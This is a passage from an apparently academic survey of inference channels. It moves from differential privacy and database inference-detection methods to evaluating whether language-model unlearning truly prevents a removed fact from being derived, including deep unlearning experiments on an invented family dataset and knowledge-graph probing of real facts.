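Dwork's proof extends the example to any database from which people can learn something they could not have predicted. The proof uses the database's answers as an encryption key. Someone who knows the secret scrambles it with the key and shares the result, which looks random to anyone who lacks access to the database. A person with access can obtain the key and unscramble the secret. In the height example, the average is the key and "two inches shorter" is the scrambled secret. Giving only random answers would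 prevent this, but it would also make the database useless.

The proof shows that damaging outside information always exists, not that any real adversary has it. It concerns statistical databases, but the reasoning seems to carry over to language models, because a useful model also gives people answers they could not have predicted. A developer therefore cannot sensibly promise that, whatever a person already knows, a model will never help them reach a secret.

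Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, limits how much one person's record can change the answers. A randomised method *A* has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set *O* of possible outputs,

Pr[*A*(*D*₁) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*₂) ∈ *O*]

If ε is 0.1, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. Someone may still learn Terry Gross's secret, but not because her own record was included.

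Methods usually achieve this by adding noise. Suppose the company in the employee table publishes the number of people in band B4. The count is four with e5 and three without, so a colleague who knows everyone else's pay could work out e5's. One person can change the count by at most one, so for ε = 0.1 the method adds random noise, typically around 10. This noise makes the count useless for a company of five people but would hardly matter for a company of 50,000.

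The US Census Bureau and several large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully, but NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. A vendor might promise, for example, that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in the data. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) to help organisations assess such promises. Claims that knowledge has been removed from a model need at least as much scrutiny, because they rarely include a checkable parameter like differential privacy's ε.

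Differential privacy is a poor tool for removing a whole topic. For a group of *c* people, the limit on how much their data can change the probability of any output grows to a factor of e^(ε*c*). With ε at 0.1, that is 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred. Dwork intended this, because differential privacy is meant to allow publishing facts about large groups while protecting individuals. A training method that protected each document this way could hide any one document's contribution and still teach the model a topic that hundreds of documents discuss. Removal claims can still use the form of the guarantee, which compares two situations and limits the difference between them.

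### Deletion as a limit on inference

Chakraborty and colleagues apply this form of promise to deletion, and distinguish three kinds of deletion. Logical deletion removes e5's salary band from query results. Physical deletion removes the stored bytes, which in the database system PostgreSQL may not happen until a clean-up process runs. Semantic deletion limits what anyone can still infer about the band.

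The usual unlearning tests fit this scheme fairly well. A model that suppresses a fact has deleted it only logically. Deeb and Roger's retraining test checks for something like physical deletion by testing whether the weights still hold the fact. Semantic deletion would also have to address whether the fact can be derived from what the model still knows.

After a deletion, an observer can learn from the remaining data, which Chakraborty and colleagues call *V*, and from the pattern of deletions, *P*. Suppose that team and title predict pay only for bands B3 and above. If the company deletes e5's team and title along with the salary to block that inference, an observer who knows about this relationship can guess that e5 earns at least B3, since otherwise the company would have had no reason to delete them. None of the systems that Chakraborty and colleagues compare controls what an observer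 can learn from the pattern.

In a model, the equivalent of *P* would be a noticeable gap in its knowledge. Such gaps matter little if the developer has already announced the topic, but they could matter more if they were narrow enough to show which facts the developer considered dangerous.

The framework compares what someone can infer after the deletion with what they could have inferred just before the value entered the database. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, had already built a system around this idea, which they call pre-insertion post-erasure equivalence, or P2E2. The system lists the dependencies through which other data bears on a value. After the deletion, this list may contain only dependencies that were already on it when the value was inserted.

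Their example uses the rule that anyone in the city of Irvine has area code 714 or 949. Suppose Alice's record receives the area code 949 first and the city later. If Alice then deletes the area code, anyone who sees the city can narrow the code down to two possibilities. Nobody could have done that from her record when the code was inserted, so the system must delete the city too. If the city was there first, it can stay. How much the system has to delete therefore depends on the order of insertion, even though the record looks the same in both cases.

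### One change of belief, with numbers

Chakraborty and colleagues limit how much seeing *V* and *P* can change an observer's belief. They do not require the final belief to be weak, because the observer may have had good information from the start.

The employee table can show how this works, with some invented percentages. Suppose a colleague knows that 40% of the company's staff earn B4, and so gives a 40% chance that e5 does. The company has deleted e5's salary but left the level, L4. If 90% of people in band B4 are at L4, and only 10% of people in other bands are, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

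(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

The probability of B4 has risen from 40% to about 86%, a ninefold increase in the odds. A limit in the style of differential privacy, with ε at 0.1, would have let it rise only to about 42%.

Suppose the company now also deletes the level, and then the manager. Its list of rules links managers to levels and levels to pay, but leaves out the link from team and title to pay. For the table below, assume that people in B4 are twice as likely as others to work for manager m10, and three times as likely to be software engineers in Ads.

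| What the company has deleted | Rules used | Change in the odds of B4 | Belief in B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Listed rules | × 9 | 86% |
| Salary and level | Listed rules | × 2 | 57% |
| Salary, level and manager | Listed rules | None | 40% |
| Salary, level and manager | Listed rules, plus the one from team and title | × 3 | 67% |

By its own list, the company has succeeded after the third deletion. But a colleague who knows how the Ads team pays its engineers still has a two-in-three chance of being right. Chakraborty and colleagues include a separate term for this kind of error:

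Leak(*V*, *P*; Σ*) ≤ Leak(*V*, *P*; Σ) + Slack(*V*, *P*; Σ* \ Σ)

Here Σ is the list of rules, Σ* is the full set of real connections, and Σ* \ Σ contains the unmodelled dependencies, which are the real connections missing from the list. The system can control the first term on the right. Someone must either bound the second term, for example by estimating how many of the real rules the list covers, or report it as a remaining risk. In the last row of the table, the first term is zero and the whole leak is slack.

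For a language model, the slack would probably be the larger term. The employee table has seven columns, so an analyst could at least consider every pair. Nobody can list every connection between the facts in a large model, so it is hard to see how anyone could put a trustworthy limit on what the list leaves out. The formula is still useful because an evaluator who uses it has to report this problem. Saying that no listed rule leads to a secret is a much weaker claim than saying that the secret is not derivable.

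Weak links can also add up. Existing systems mostly treat a dependency as either certain or absent, so they might ignore both the link from manager to pay and the link from team and title to pay. If the company left all three cells in place and the two links were independent, together they would multiply the odds by six and raise the belief to 80%. The links would actually overlap, since all of m10's staff in the table work in Ads, but the general problem remains.

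Whether the 86% in the first row counts as a leak depends on the reference point. It is a large leak compared with the 40% based on company-wide pay. But suppose the company recorded e5's level a week before the salary, when the career ladder and the colleagues' pay were already known. The colleague could then have reached 86% before e5's salary was in the database, so under P2E2, deleting the salary alone would be enough.

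Even a sound guarantee can stop holding, because new records may strengthen a link that used to be weak, and a better predictive model may make the deleted value easier to guess. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore want deletion to come with a certificate that states the limit on leakage, the dependencies it assumes and the outputs an observer can see. The certificate is only a proposal, but a claim to have removed knowledge from a model would be much easier to judge if it came with the same details.

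### Choosing a reference point for a model

The usual tests already use a reference point, but it is seldom carefully chosen. An evaluator who reports that a model has fallen to 25% on WMDP is comparing it with random guessing, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that a test-taker who knows no biology can beat that baseline.

A model trained without the removed data is a closer equivalent of the database before insertion. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" for unlearning. Comparing an unlearned model with it shows whether unlearning did as well as leaving the data out would have, without faulting the method for what a model could work out without that data. However, even a developer who can afford the retraining has to decide which documents to leave out.

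Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's own photographs, some taken at Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey. Training is also partly random, so two models trained on the same data may give different answers. An evaluator would need several retrained models to know whether a small difference is more than chance.

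This comparison can completely hide a model's ability to derive the target fact. If a model trained without the fact can derive it from the remaining data, an unlearned model that derives it equally well gets a perfect result. How often models do this is an empirical question. The comparison alone shows only whether unlearning matched filtering, not whether either method prevented derivation.

An evaluator can also compare the model with public sources. If a user could find the same information with a search engine, the model may add little to the risk. Bogen and colleagues raise this possibility but do not try to settle it. This comparison keeps an evaluator from treating every textbook fact as a dangerous leak. But it leaves out the work of finding, choosing and combining the facts, which a rule about collections is meant to protect. Even if every number in the agency's phone book were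 available somewhere, the whole book would still save an adversary a great deal of effort. An evaluator who uses public sources should therefore specify how much time and skill the searcher has.

The last candidate is a user without any model. Comparing what people can do with and without the model comes closest to measuring the actual harm, and it counts help with reasoning as well as facts. The result depends heavily on who the users are. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has a set of instructions and needs only one innocuous detail explained. An expert would gain nothing from that explanation, and a complete beginner might not know to ask for it. Averaging over all three could hide the model's effect on the one person it helped.

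This comparison is also a poor test of the removal itself. A model may still help users a lot through general reasoning after a developer has removed every target fact, or help them little because they already knew the facts the developer failed to remove. The comparison suits a claim that a model is safe to release better than a claim that some knowledge is gone. A developer who wants to make both claims needs more than one reference point. For example, a model that explains a user's own notes could enable that user to do something they could not have done alone, even if it matches a model trained without the hazardous data and contains nothing that is not in a library.

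## Finding channels in a database

Once an organisation has a secrecy policy and a reference point, it still has to find the channels through which a user could reach each secret. Database researchers first searched the design of the database, which they could do before it held any data. Later researchers also searched the data and the questions users had asked, which finds more channels but takes more effort.

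### Looking for a second path

In 1988 the computer scientist Thomas Hinke published a method that treats detection as a search through a graph. An analyst who uses it works in four steps:

1. Draw a node for each kind of thing that the data describe, such as projects, people and companies.
2. Draw an edge between two nodes if the database, or common knowledge in the field, connects them.
3. Label each edge as classified or unclassified.
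4. For each classified edge, look for another path between the same two nodes that uses only unclassified edges.

Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, gives the example of a research site that wants to hide which companies support a sensitive project. The site's records contain these links:

| Link | Label |
|---|---|
| Project – company that supports it | Classified |
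| Project – meeting | Unclassified |
| Meeting – person who attends | Classified |
| Meeting – contact | Unclassified |
| Contact – person | Unclassified |
| Person – company they work for | Unclassified |

A contact is a member of staff who books a meeting room or escorts a visitor. One path from project to company runs through the people who attend the project's meetings, but attendance is classified, which closes that path. Another path, project – meeting – contact – person – company, has no classified edge. If a user sees that the same employee booked the room for a meeting on project X-1 and escorted a visitor from company XYZ, the user can guess that the visitor attended the meeting and that XYZ therefore supports the project.

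The guess relies on two rules, that a visitor who shares a contact with a meeting attended it, and that a company supports a project if its staff go to the project's meetings. The analyst did not have to write down either rule to find the channel. In the database security proceedings of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP, 1992), Hinke and Harry Delugach count this among the method's important results. But the analyst must draw every edge, and would have missed this channel without knowing that the site records who escorts its visitors.

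After finding a path, the analyst classifies one of its edges and searches again, in case another path remains. Chen estimates that the total work grows with the fifth power of the number of nodes, *N*, because one search takes about *N*² steps, there are up to *N*² pairs of nodes, and each pair may need almost *N* rounds. A design with 50 nodes would need roughly 300 million steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

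The bigger problem is false alarms. People bank with companies as well as working for them, so the search also finds a path from the project to the visitor's bank. Chen describes two remedies. The analyst can use narrower types, so that a bank and a defence contractor no longer count as the same kind of node, and can write rules that discard weak paths. Suppose a mission's destination country is secret but the languages its staff speak are unclassified. English points to too many countries to be useful, while Persian points mainly to Iran. A rule might ignore English and any language that fewer than 30% of the staff speak.

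Chen's claim that this approach never misses an inference path can be true only of paths made from edges the analyst has drawn, and only before the filtering starts. On a mission with one Persian speaker among ten staff, the 30% rule would discard what might be the best clue.

### How far a fact's influence reaches

A path search treats every edge as equally strong. In 1987 Matthew Morgenstern proposed measuring how much one fact reveals about another. In the version that Chen attributes to Morgenstern and Dorothy Denning, the measure is

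INFER(*x* → *y*) = (*H*(*y*) − *H*ₓ(*y*)) / *H*(*y*)

*H*(*y*) is a user's uncertainty about *y*, in bits, and *H*ₓ(*y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the user knows *x*. The fraction of uncertainty that *x* removes is (*H*(*y*) − *H*ₓ(*y*)) / *H*(*y*), which is 0 if *x* reveals nothing about *y* and 1 if *x* fully determines *y*. The analyst chooses a threshold, ε, and the sphere of influence of *x* contains every fact for which this fraction exceeds ε. A database is safe if the sphere of influence of the data a user may see contains nothing above that user's clearance.

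In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a colleague who did not know e5's level gave a 40% chance of band B4, or 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether e5 is at L4 reduces this to 0.46 bits on average, so INFER is about 0.53. This link counts as a channel if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.6.

Influence also weakens along a chain. In Chen's example, knowing the street where someone lives reveals a little about who they are, and knowing who works on a project reveals a little about the project, so knowing the street reveals even less about the project. A path search would report that chain no differently from a direct link. But the measure tests one visible fact at a time, so it can miss weak clues that add up.

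Chen names two serious drawbacks of this measure. *H*ₓ(*y*) is usually hard, and sometimes impossible, to work out. The measure also does not account for the effort an inference takes. An encrypted message generally determines the original text, because someone could try every key, so INFER would be 1 even if the search would take too long to be practical.

Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt, Xiaolei Qian and Mark Stickel, of the research institute SRI International, made a similar complaint in the IFIP proceedings. They found Morgenstern's approach appealing in theory but impractical for realistic problems. An alternative based on Bayesian probability needed figures that nobody could estimate precisely. They were investigating a looser method. For example, an analyst using it could estimate the likelihood that an aircraft is going to one of five airports without having to estimate the likelihood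 for each airport.

### Adding what users already know

The same SRI group was developing a tool called DISSECT, which draws a database design as a graph and highlights the channels it finds. In their example, one table gives each flight's number, departure time and destination, a second gives the type of mission for each flight number, and a third gives the cargo. The secret is which mission goes with which departure. Anyone who can read the first two tables can match them by flight number, so the designer classifies the mission table.

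This closes the deductive channel, but a user who knows what a plane is carrying may still guess its mission. The database contains no rule that links cargo to missions, so DISSECT is meant to prompt the designer for such links, add them to the graph and search again. The new channel is abductive because the user has to assume that a certain cargo goes with a certain mission. Garvey and colleagues expected deductive channels to be fairly rare and easy to find, and abductive and probabilistic ones to be more common and harder to spot.

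Like Ashby and colleagues, the SRI group criticised earlier researchers for considering only stored information. Yet a year later Qian, Stickel and colleagues (1993), in *Detection and elimination of inference channels in multilevel relational database systems*, initially focused DISSECT only on channels that depend entirely on stored information, evidently because outside knowledge was harder to handle.

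Garvey and colleagues accepted that preventing every inference would require a complete model of what users might know, which they called "generally impractical", and recognising everything that follows from that knowledge, which they called "generally impossible". Asking the designer about every pair of attributes would take too long, since a database with 200 attributes has 19,900 pairs. They hoped to ask only about the most important links, and to have the tool build up its background knowledge with use.

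Hinke and Delugach proposed storing the outside knowledge in the tool itself. Their design, AERIE, separates common knowledge from specialist knowledge. In their example, a manufacturer's records show where it ships heavy equipment, and the secret is that a construction project exists. A specialist knows that construction involves digging, pushing and carrying, and knows which machines do each. An order from Bridgeport, California, for a backhoe, a type of digger, therefore suggests a project there.

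Recording the source of each supporting fact also shows what the designer can do about a channel. If every fact is common knowledge, no label in the database can protect the secret. If every fact is either common or specialist knowledge, an expert can still infer the secret, so it will be hard to protect. Classifying data can break the channel only if the channel depends on something in the database.

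### Searching the data and the queries

A search of a database's design misses links that hold only in the data, and it may report channels that nobody is using. Yip and Levitt address both problems in *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System*. Their system records each user's queries and the answers returned, then works out which rows in different answers must describe the same person or thing.

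It uses six rules. The examples below apply them to the employee table as it was before the company deleted e5's salary band. In these examples, staff can query names and salary bands separately but never together.

| Rule | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Split query | Divide an answer into rows that meet another query's condition and rows that do not | A list of Ads staff with their levels divides into e1, e2 and e5 at L4, and e3 at L5 |
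| Subsume | Use the fact that every row of one answer must also appear in a larger one | A query for the bands of everyone at L4 returns only B4, so e1, e2 and e5 earn B4 |
| Unique characteristic | Match rows that are the only ones of their kind | One list gives names and locations, another gives locations and bands. Each has one row for SEA, so e4 earns B4 |
| Overlapping | Match rows when the number that could match equals the number that must | Exactly one person in Ads is at L5, and only e3 fits, so e3 has the band listed for L5 |
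| Complementary | Remove the rows already matched and compare the rest | With the four L4 staff and their bands removed, only e3 and B5 remain |
| Functional dependency | Fill in a value that another value fixes | If level fixes the band, a new colleague at L4 must earn B4 |

When a user makes a query, the system compares it with all the user's earlier queries. It also generates the queries whose answers the user could now work out and compares those too, repeating until the rules produce nothing new. This resembles computing a deductive closure, except that it starts from what one person has seen instead of everything they are allowed to see. If administrators suspect two people of working together, they can run the system on both sets of queries at once.

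Yip and Levitt built a prototype in about 4,000 lines of code and tested it with random tables and queries on a 1990s workstation. In one experiment, each query returned 50 rows and the table grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. Queries took roughly two seconds each to process at every table size, and processing was generally slightly faster on larger tables because the answers overlapped less. Queries that returned more rows or columns took longer, averaging tens of seconds at the slowest settings. The time per query also rose as queries accumulated, because the system had to compare each new one with all the others.

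The researchers conclude that the method is practical when users retrieve little data relative to the size of the database. They add that a user who makes many large, overlapping queries is behaving suspiciously anyway. That argument is reasonable for a payroll system, where most people look up a few records at a time, but less convincing for a database that analysts query heavily as part of their job.

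### Raising labels

The usual way to close a channel found at design time is to raise the label of some of the supporting data, so that users with low clearances can no longer see all of it. When the link between two kinds of thing is secret, Garvey and colleagues suggest storing it separately at a higher level, as Acme could do with names and salaries. They also suggest raising the label of data that appear in several sensitive relationships, because one change may close several channels. Each newly classified item is also a secret, so the analyst has to check whether users with low clearances can infer it from the data they can still see.

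Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Maximizing Sharing of Protected Information*, write channels as constraints on the labels. In their hospital example, a patient's employer and insurer together reveal the patient's insurance plan, which is more sensitive. If λ stands for the label of an item, the constraint is

λ(employer) ⊔ λ(insurer) ⪰ λ(plan)

The symbol ⊔ gives the lowest level that covers both labels, and ⪰ means "at least as high as". Anyone cleared to see both the employer and the insurer must therefore also be cleared to see the plan. The hospital can meet this constraint by raising the label on either the employer or the insurer.

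When there are many channels, these choices interact. Suppose a salary can be inferred from level combined with any one of manager, team or title. Raising the label on level closes all three channels and hides only one column, whereas closing them by raising the labels on manager, team and title hides three. The analyst may have to compare a great many combinations to be sure of finding the smallest set, and 30 columns allow more than a billion. Dawson and colleagues note that finding the best solution is often NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. In *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading*, Stickel (1994) nevertheless used a procedure designed for proving theorems to search for the solution with the lowest total cost.

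Dawson and colleagues aim for a weaker goal, which they call a minimal classification. It satisfies every constraint without classifying any item higher than necessary, given the other labels. Raising manager, team and title would qualify, because lowering any one of the three would reopen a channel. A different set of labels might hide less, but a minimal classification can be found quickly. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the constraints if these contain no loops, and to the square of that size at worst.

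They also allow upper limits on labels, for information that some users already have. If a hospital's care providers know each patient's illness, classifying the illness above their clearance would not hide it from them. Without such a limit, the algorithm might only appear to close a channel by raising the label on information they already know.

### Hiding more cells

Raising the label on a column hides it for every row, even if only one person's data need protection. The alternative is to hide individual cells. Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, first tested hiding only the sensitive cells. They blanked out sensitive values in the state column of a synthetic table of tax records, which had 14 columns and 10 known rules, and ran a data-cleaning program on the result. The program recovered the right state every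 time.

Their remedy aims at a strict standard called full deniability. For every sensitive cell *c*\*,

*I*(*c*\* | *V*, *S*) = *I*(*c*\* | *V*₀, *S*)

Here *I* is the set of values that the cell could have, as far as the user can tell. *V* is what the user sees, *V*₀ is the same table with every cell blank, and *S* is the list of rules. A leak occurs if the visible data let the user rule out even one value that the blank table would have allowed. According to Pappachan and colleagues, earlier methods counted a leak only if the user could work out the exact value.

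Part of their own example shows how the method works. Bobby wants to hide his hourly pay, which is 200.

| Name | Postcode | State | Role | Hours | Hourly pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobby | 54231 | CA | Faculty | 40 | (hidden) | 8,000 |
| Carrie | 53567 | CA | Faculty | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Danny | 54231 | CA | Staff | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |

Suppose a database hides Bobby's hourly pay, and three rules hold. People with the same role in the same state have the same hourly pay, a postcode determines the state, and total pay is hours times hourly pay. The third rule would reveal Bobby's hourly pay, so the system also hides his total pay. The first rule would reveal it too, because Carrie has the same role in the same state. The system can block this by hiding one of the cells the rule depends on, such as Bobby's state.

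But Danny has the same postcode as Bobby and lives in California, so a user can recover Bobby's state with the second rule. The system must now hide another cell, perhaps Danny's postcode. It repeats this check for each cell it hides, until no rule reveals any of them. Protecting one number has meant hiding three more cells, one of them Danny's. If the system had hidden Bobby's role instead of his state, it would have needed to hide only two more, since none of these rules reveals the role. The choice that hides the fewest cells therefore depends on channels that the system may find only later.

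Pappachan and colleagues report that, in tests on two datasets, the method hid a minimal number of extra cells and scaled well with the size of the database and the amount of sensitive data. The number of extra cells will depend heavily on the rules, because each added rule can force the system to hide more. Pappachan and colleagues also offer a relaxed version, *k*-percentile deniability, which allows some narrowing of the possible values.

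The guarantee requires that cells be independent except where a listed rule connects them, that users not share their answers, and that users not know which cells are sensitive. A user who knew that the system had hidden Danny's postcode to protect Bobby's state could conclude that the two postcodes matched, and so that Bobby lives in California. Chakraborty and colleagues warned about this same leak through the pattern of deletions.

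### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds a channel, the analyst can check it and close it. An empty result is much harder to interpret. Hinke and Delugach give three possible explanations: there is no channel, the tool needed more time, or a better tool would have found one.

More search time does not always settle whether a secret can be inferred. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, who gave one of the earliest formal accounts of the problem, pointed out that for most interesting systems of inference, the best available procedure will eventually confirm that a secret follows if it does, but may run forever if it does not. Chen's summary of their work leaves open which system of inference an analyst should choose, and a simple one avoids this difficulty. Garvey and colleagues thought that a logic without functions, similar to the database language Datalog, would be adequate. Datalog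 rules can produce only a finite number of new facts from a finite database, so the search always ends, but the analyst may have to leave out some of the ways people reason.

A search for channels can take too long even if it is guaranteed to finish. Researchers at UC Davis describe the general inference problem as NP-complete, giving the example of deciding whether two logical expressions are equivalent. They did not try to detect every inference, but argued that detection makes an attack harder and may force the attacker to ask more questions, which other monitoring could notice. Garvey and colleagues also aimed only to remove many of the most serious channels. They preferred to search the database's design rather than its data, because a design search has to be repeated only when the design changes, while a data search has to be repeated whenever the data change.

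These replies are a good defence of using detection to improve security. They don't support the claim that no channels remain, which none of these researchers made for a real database.

### What detection needs

All of these methods depend on the same three things:

- **Listed facts.** The analyst needs a list of what the user can see, whether as the nodes of a graph, the columns of a design, the cells of a table or the answers to past queries. A database can supply most of this list automatically.
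- **Listed rules.** The analyst needs to know how the facts connect. Hinke's method needs only the links, and DISSECT relies partly on the designer to supply them. Yip and Levitt find some connections in the answers themselves. Pappachan and colleagues used a program that discovers rules in a table, but a program of that kind cannot find a connection to something the table leaves out.
- **A known reasoner.** The analyst has to decide what the user already knows, which kinds of inference the user can make, how much effort the user can spend and whether users work together. A search that assumes a lone clerk with no specialist knowledge will miss what a team of experts could infer from the same records.

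## Finding channels in a language model, and what closing them costs

A language model comes with no list of its facts or rules, and no known reasoner. Researchers have worked around this in two main ways. Some teach a model about an invented world, so they know every fact in it and can write the rules themselves. Others take real facts from a public collection and ask the model about them one at a time.

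### An invented world

The public collections of real facts that Wu and colleagues first considered were noisy and incomplete. For instance, they recorded that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. Few of the recorded facts followed from others. The researchers therefore invented the families of Camila Flores and Wyatt Ross. These include 100 people over four generations, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. The researchers also wrote 48 rules for deriving one relationship from others.

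They fine-tuned four models (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) until the models had memorised these facts. Then they chose 55 target facts, five for each of 11 relationships such as "child" or "niece", and tried to remove them one at a time.

Their standard for success is *deep unlearning*. Write *K* for the facts a model knew beforehand, *U* for the facts it loses, and *R* for the rules. A method has deeply unlearned a target fact *k* if

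*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

which means that the target is not in the deductive closure of the retained knowledge, *K* \ *U*. This is the strict database test applied to a single secret. If the model no longer gives the target fact but the fact still follows from what is left, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

To deeply unlearn a target fact, a method has to break every way of deriving it. A minimal removal set is a set of facts whose removal does this, but where restoring any one of them would make the target derivable again. A target can have several such sets.

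Suppose a model knows the birth years and jobs of Camila, Wyatt and Xavier, which makes six facts, and these four facts about how they are related:

- A: Camila's child is Wyatt (the target fact)
- B: Camila's husband is Xavier
- C: Wyatt's father is Xavier
- D: Wyatt's mother is Camila

Suppose also that only two rules apply: D alone implies A, and B and C together imply A. A method therefore has to remove A, D and either B or C, so the minimal removal sets are {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}.

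Wu and colleagues score a method with two measures:

Recall = max over *U*\* of |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|

Accuracy = |(*K* \ *U*\*) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *U*\*|

Recall is the share of a minimal removal set, *U*\*, that the model has lost, using whichever set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model has kept. Four imaginary methods would score as follows:

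| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Does A still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 = 0.33 | 7/7 = 1 | Yes |
| A, D and one job | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6/7 = 0.86 | Yes, from B and C |
| A, B and D | 3/3 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 | No |
| A, B, C, D and two birth years | 3/3 = 1 | 4/7 = 0.57 | No |

If recall is below 1, the target can still be derived. Blocking every derivation would require removing every fact in at least one minimal removal set, which would make recall 1. A method that removes nine of the ten necessary facts has made progress but has not closed the channel.

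Finding the minimal set that a method comes closest to removing can be NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues sample minimal sets instead. For each way of deriving the target, their program removes one supporting fact at random. It does the same for each fact it removes, then restores any fact it didn't need to remove. Repeating this gave between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the targets. The program may miss the best match, in which case the reported recall is slightly too low.

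### One fact at a time

The experiment covered gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that use a copy of the model trained to memorise the target fact even more thoroughly. One of these, task vector, moves the original weights in the opposite direction to the change that this training made in the copy. The other, Who's Harry Potter, lowers the probability of the words that the copy favours. The table gives each method's average accuracy once its recall reached at least 0.8.

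| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. In the best result, gradient ascent on Llama 2 erased 23% of the model's other facts to unlearn one target. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but deep unlearning of a single fact can require removing more than ten facts. The damage was also mostly to related knowledge. At the same level of recall, gradient ascent left the two Llama models with over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

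The methods did badly, but each trained only against the target fact, without information about which other facts supported it, so it could affect those facts only through side effects. The experiment therefore shows that when ordinary unlearning closes channels incidentally, it also damages a great deal else. It does not test training against a whole minimal removal set, which might work better if a developer knew one.

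In other respects the test may be too lenient. The threshold of 0.8 can leave a target derivable. A fact counts as lost when the model stops answering a question about it, even though the model may only be suppressing it. The models also learned the families through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such knowledge is easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

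The three better methods worked best on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models better represent how facts are connected, so that removing one fact disturbs the right related facts. This is still a guess, because they tested only four models, which came from different developers and generations.

Even this invented world has dependencies that the 48 rules don't cover. The rules use only family relationships, but children also take their father's surname, were usually born in the same state as a parent, and have birth years that depend on their mother's. A model could therefore pass the test of deep unlearning while a user could still make a fair guess about how Wyatt Ross and Xavier Ross were related, because they share a surname and were born a generation apart.

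### Questioning a model about real facts

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts stored as triplets. It has more than a million facts, drawn largely from Wikipedia and its structured companion, Wikidata, and links 123,182 people, places and other things through 37 kinds of relation.

The graph suggests what to ask, but a fact counts only if the model accepts it. The researchers ask whether a certain relation holds between two things, let the model choose between "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and read off the probability *p* of each answer. They measure the model's uncertainty in bits:

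*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fact passes if "Yes" is the most likely answer and *H* is at most 1. A model evenly split between "Yes" and "Unknown" has an *H* of exactly 1. Before using the probabilities, the researchers adjusted them to match how often each model was right, because Llama 3 8B in particular was right far more often than its probabilities suggested.

To find the facts that support a target, they then work outwards from its subject:

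1. Take everything within three links of the subject in the graph, and ask the model how the subject relates to each.
2. Keep the facts that pass, and repeat the step from the things they lead to.
3. Ask which of all these things the model connects to the other end of the target fact.
4. Discard every fact that is not on a path of at most three links between the two ends.

This method is close to Hinke's search for a second path through a database design, except that the model's answers supply the edges. It takes about 20 seconds per target. It can find a connection missing from the graph, but only if one of the 37 relations describes it and the things it links are already near each other in the graph. Wei and colleagues accept that the method cannot capture everything a model knows, but argue that a real adversary would also have to start from commonly known things and relations.

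Developers can also get facts from the text they want the model to forget. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, used a program to extract triplets from the two collections in the MUSE benchmark, and found 24,763 facts in the news articles and 41,123 in the Harry Potter books. MUSE's questions covered only 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the Harry Potter facts. A model could therefore score low on such a benchmark and still know most of the text.

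About a third of the extracted facts also appeared in the retained text, which the model was supposed to remember. Jiang and colleagues drop these facts from the test and generate about four questions for each of the rest. But they drop a fact only if the identical triplet appears in the retained text. They would drop the fact that Camila's child was Wyatt if the retained text stated it, but not if the text said only that Camila's husband was Wyatt's father. In the second case, they would count a correct answer as a failure of unlearning, even though the developer had left an inference channel to the fact in the retained text.

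### A judge in place of rules

Real facts come without a list of rules, so Wei and colleagues gave the supporting facts to a second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and asked it to rate from 0 to 5 how well the target followed from them. They told it to use only those facts and gave it worked examples. In one example, a model knows that Rome is the capital of Italy and that Italy is in Europe, and the inference that Rome is in Europe rates 5. In another, a model is less sure that Einstein worked at Princeton University, but knows that Princeton is in New Jersey and that New Jersey is in the United States, and the inference that Einstein lived in the United States rates 3.

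The judge replaces both the rules and the reasoner. It can handle inferences that are only likely, such as the one about Einstein, which a strict rule would either accept or reject. But nobody can inspect the judge's rules, so it may miss a link without anyone noticing. With a written list, an evaluator who finds a link missing can add it.

To check the judge, the researchers took 50 targets, hid some of the supporting facts at random, and asked three PhD students to rate the same material. The students' ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. When the students gave a lower score, they had missed some of the paths, often among 50 to 100 supporting facts. The judge's lower scores typically came from missing an inference of several steps. Because the students followed the same instructions as the judge, their agreement with it is better evidence that the judge applied the scale properly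 than that the scale measures what an adversary could infer.

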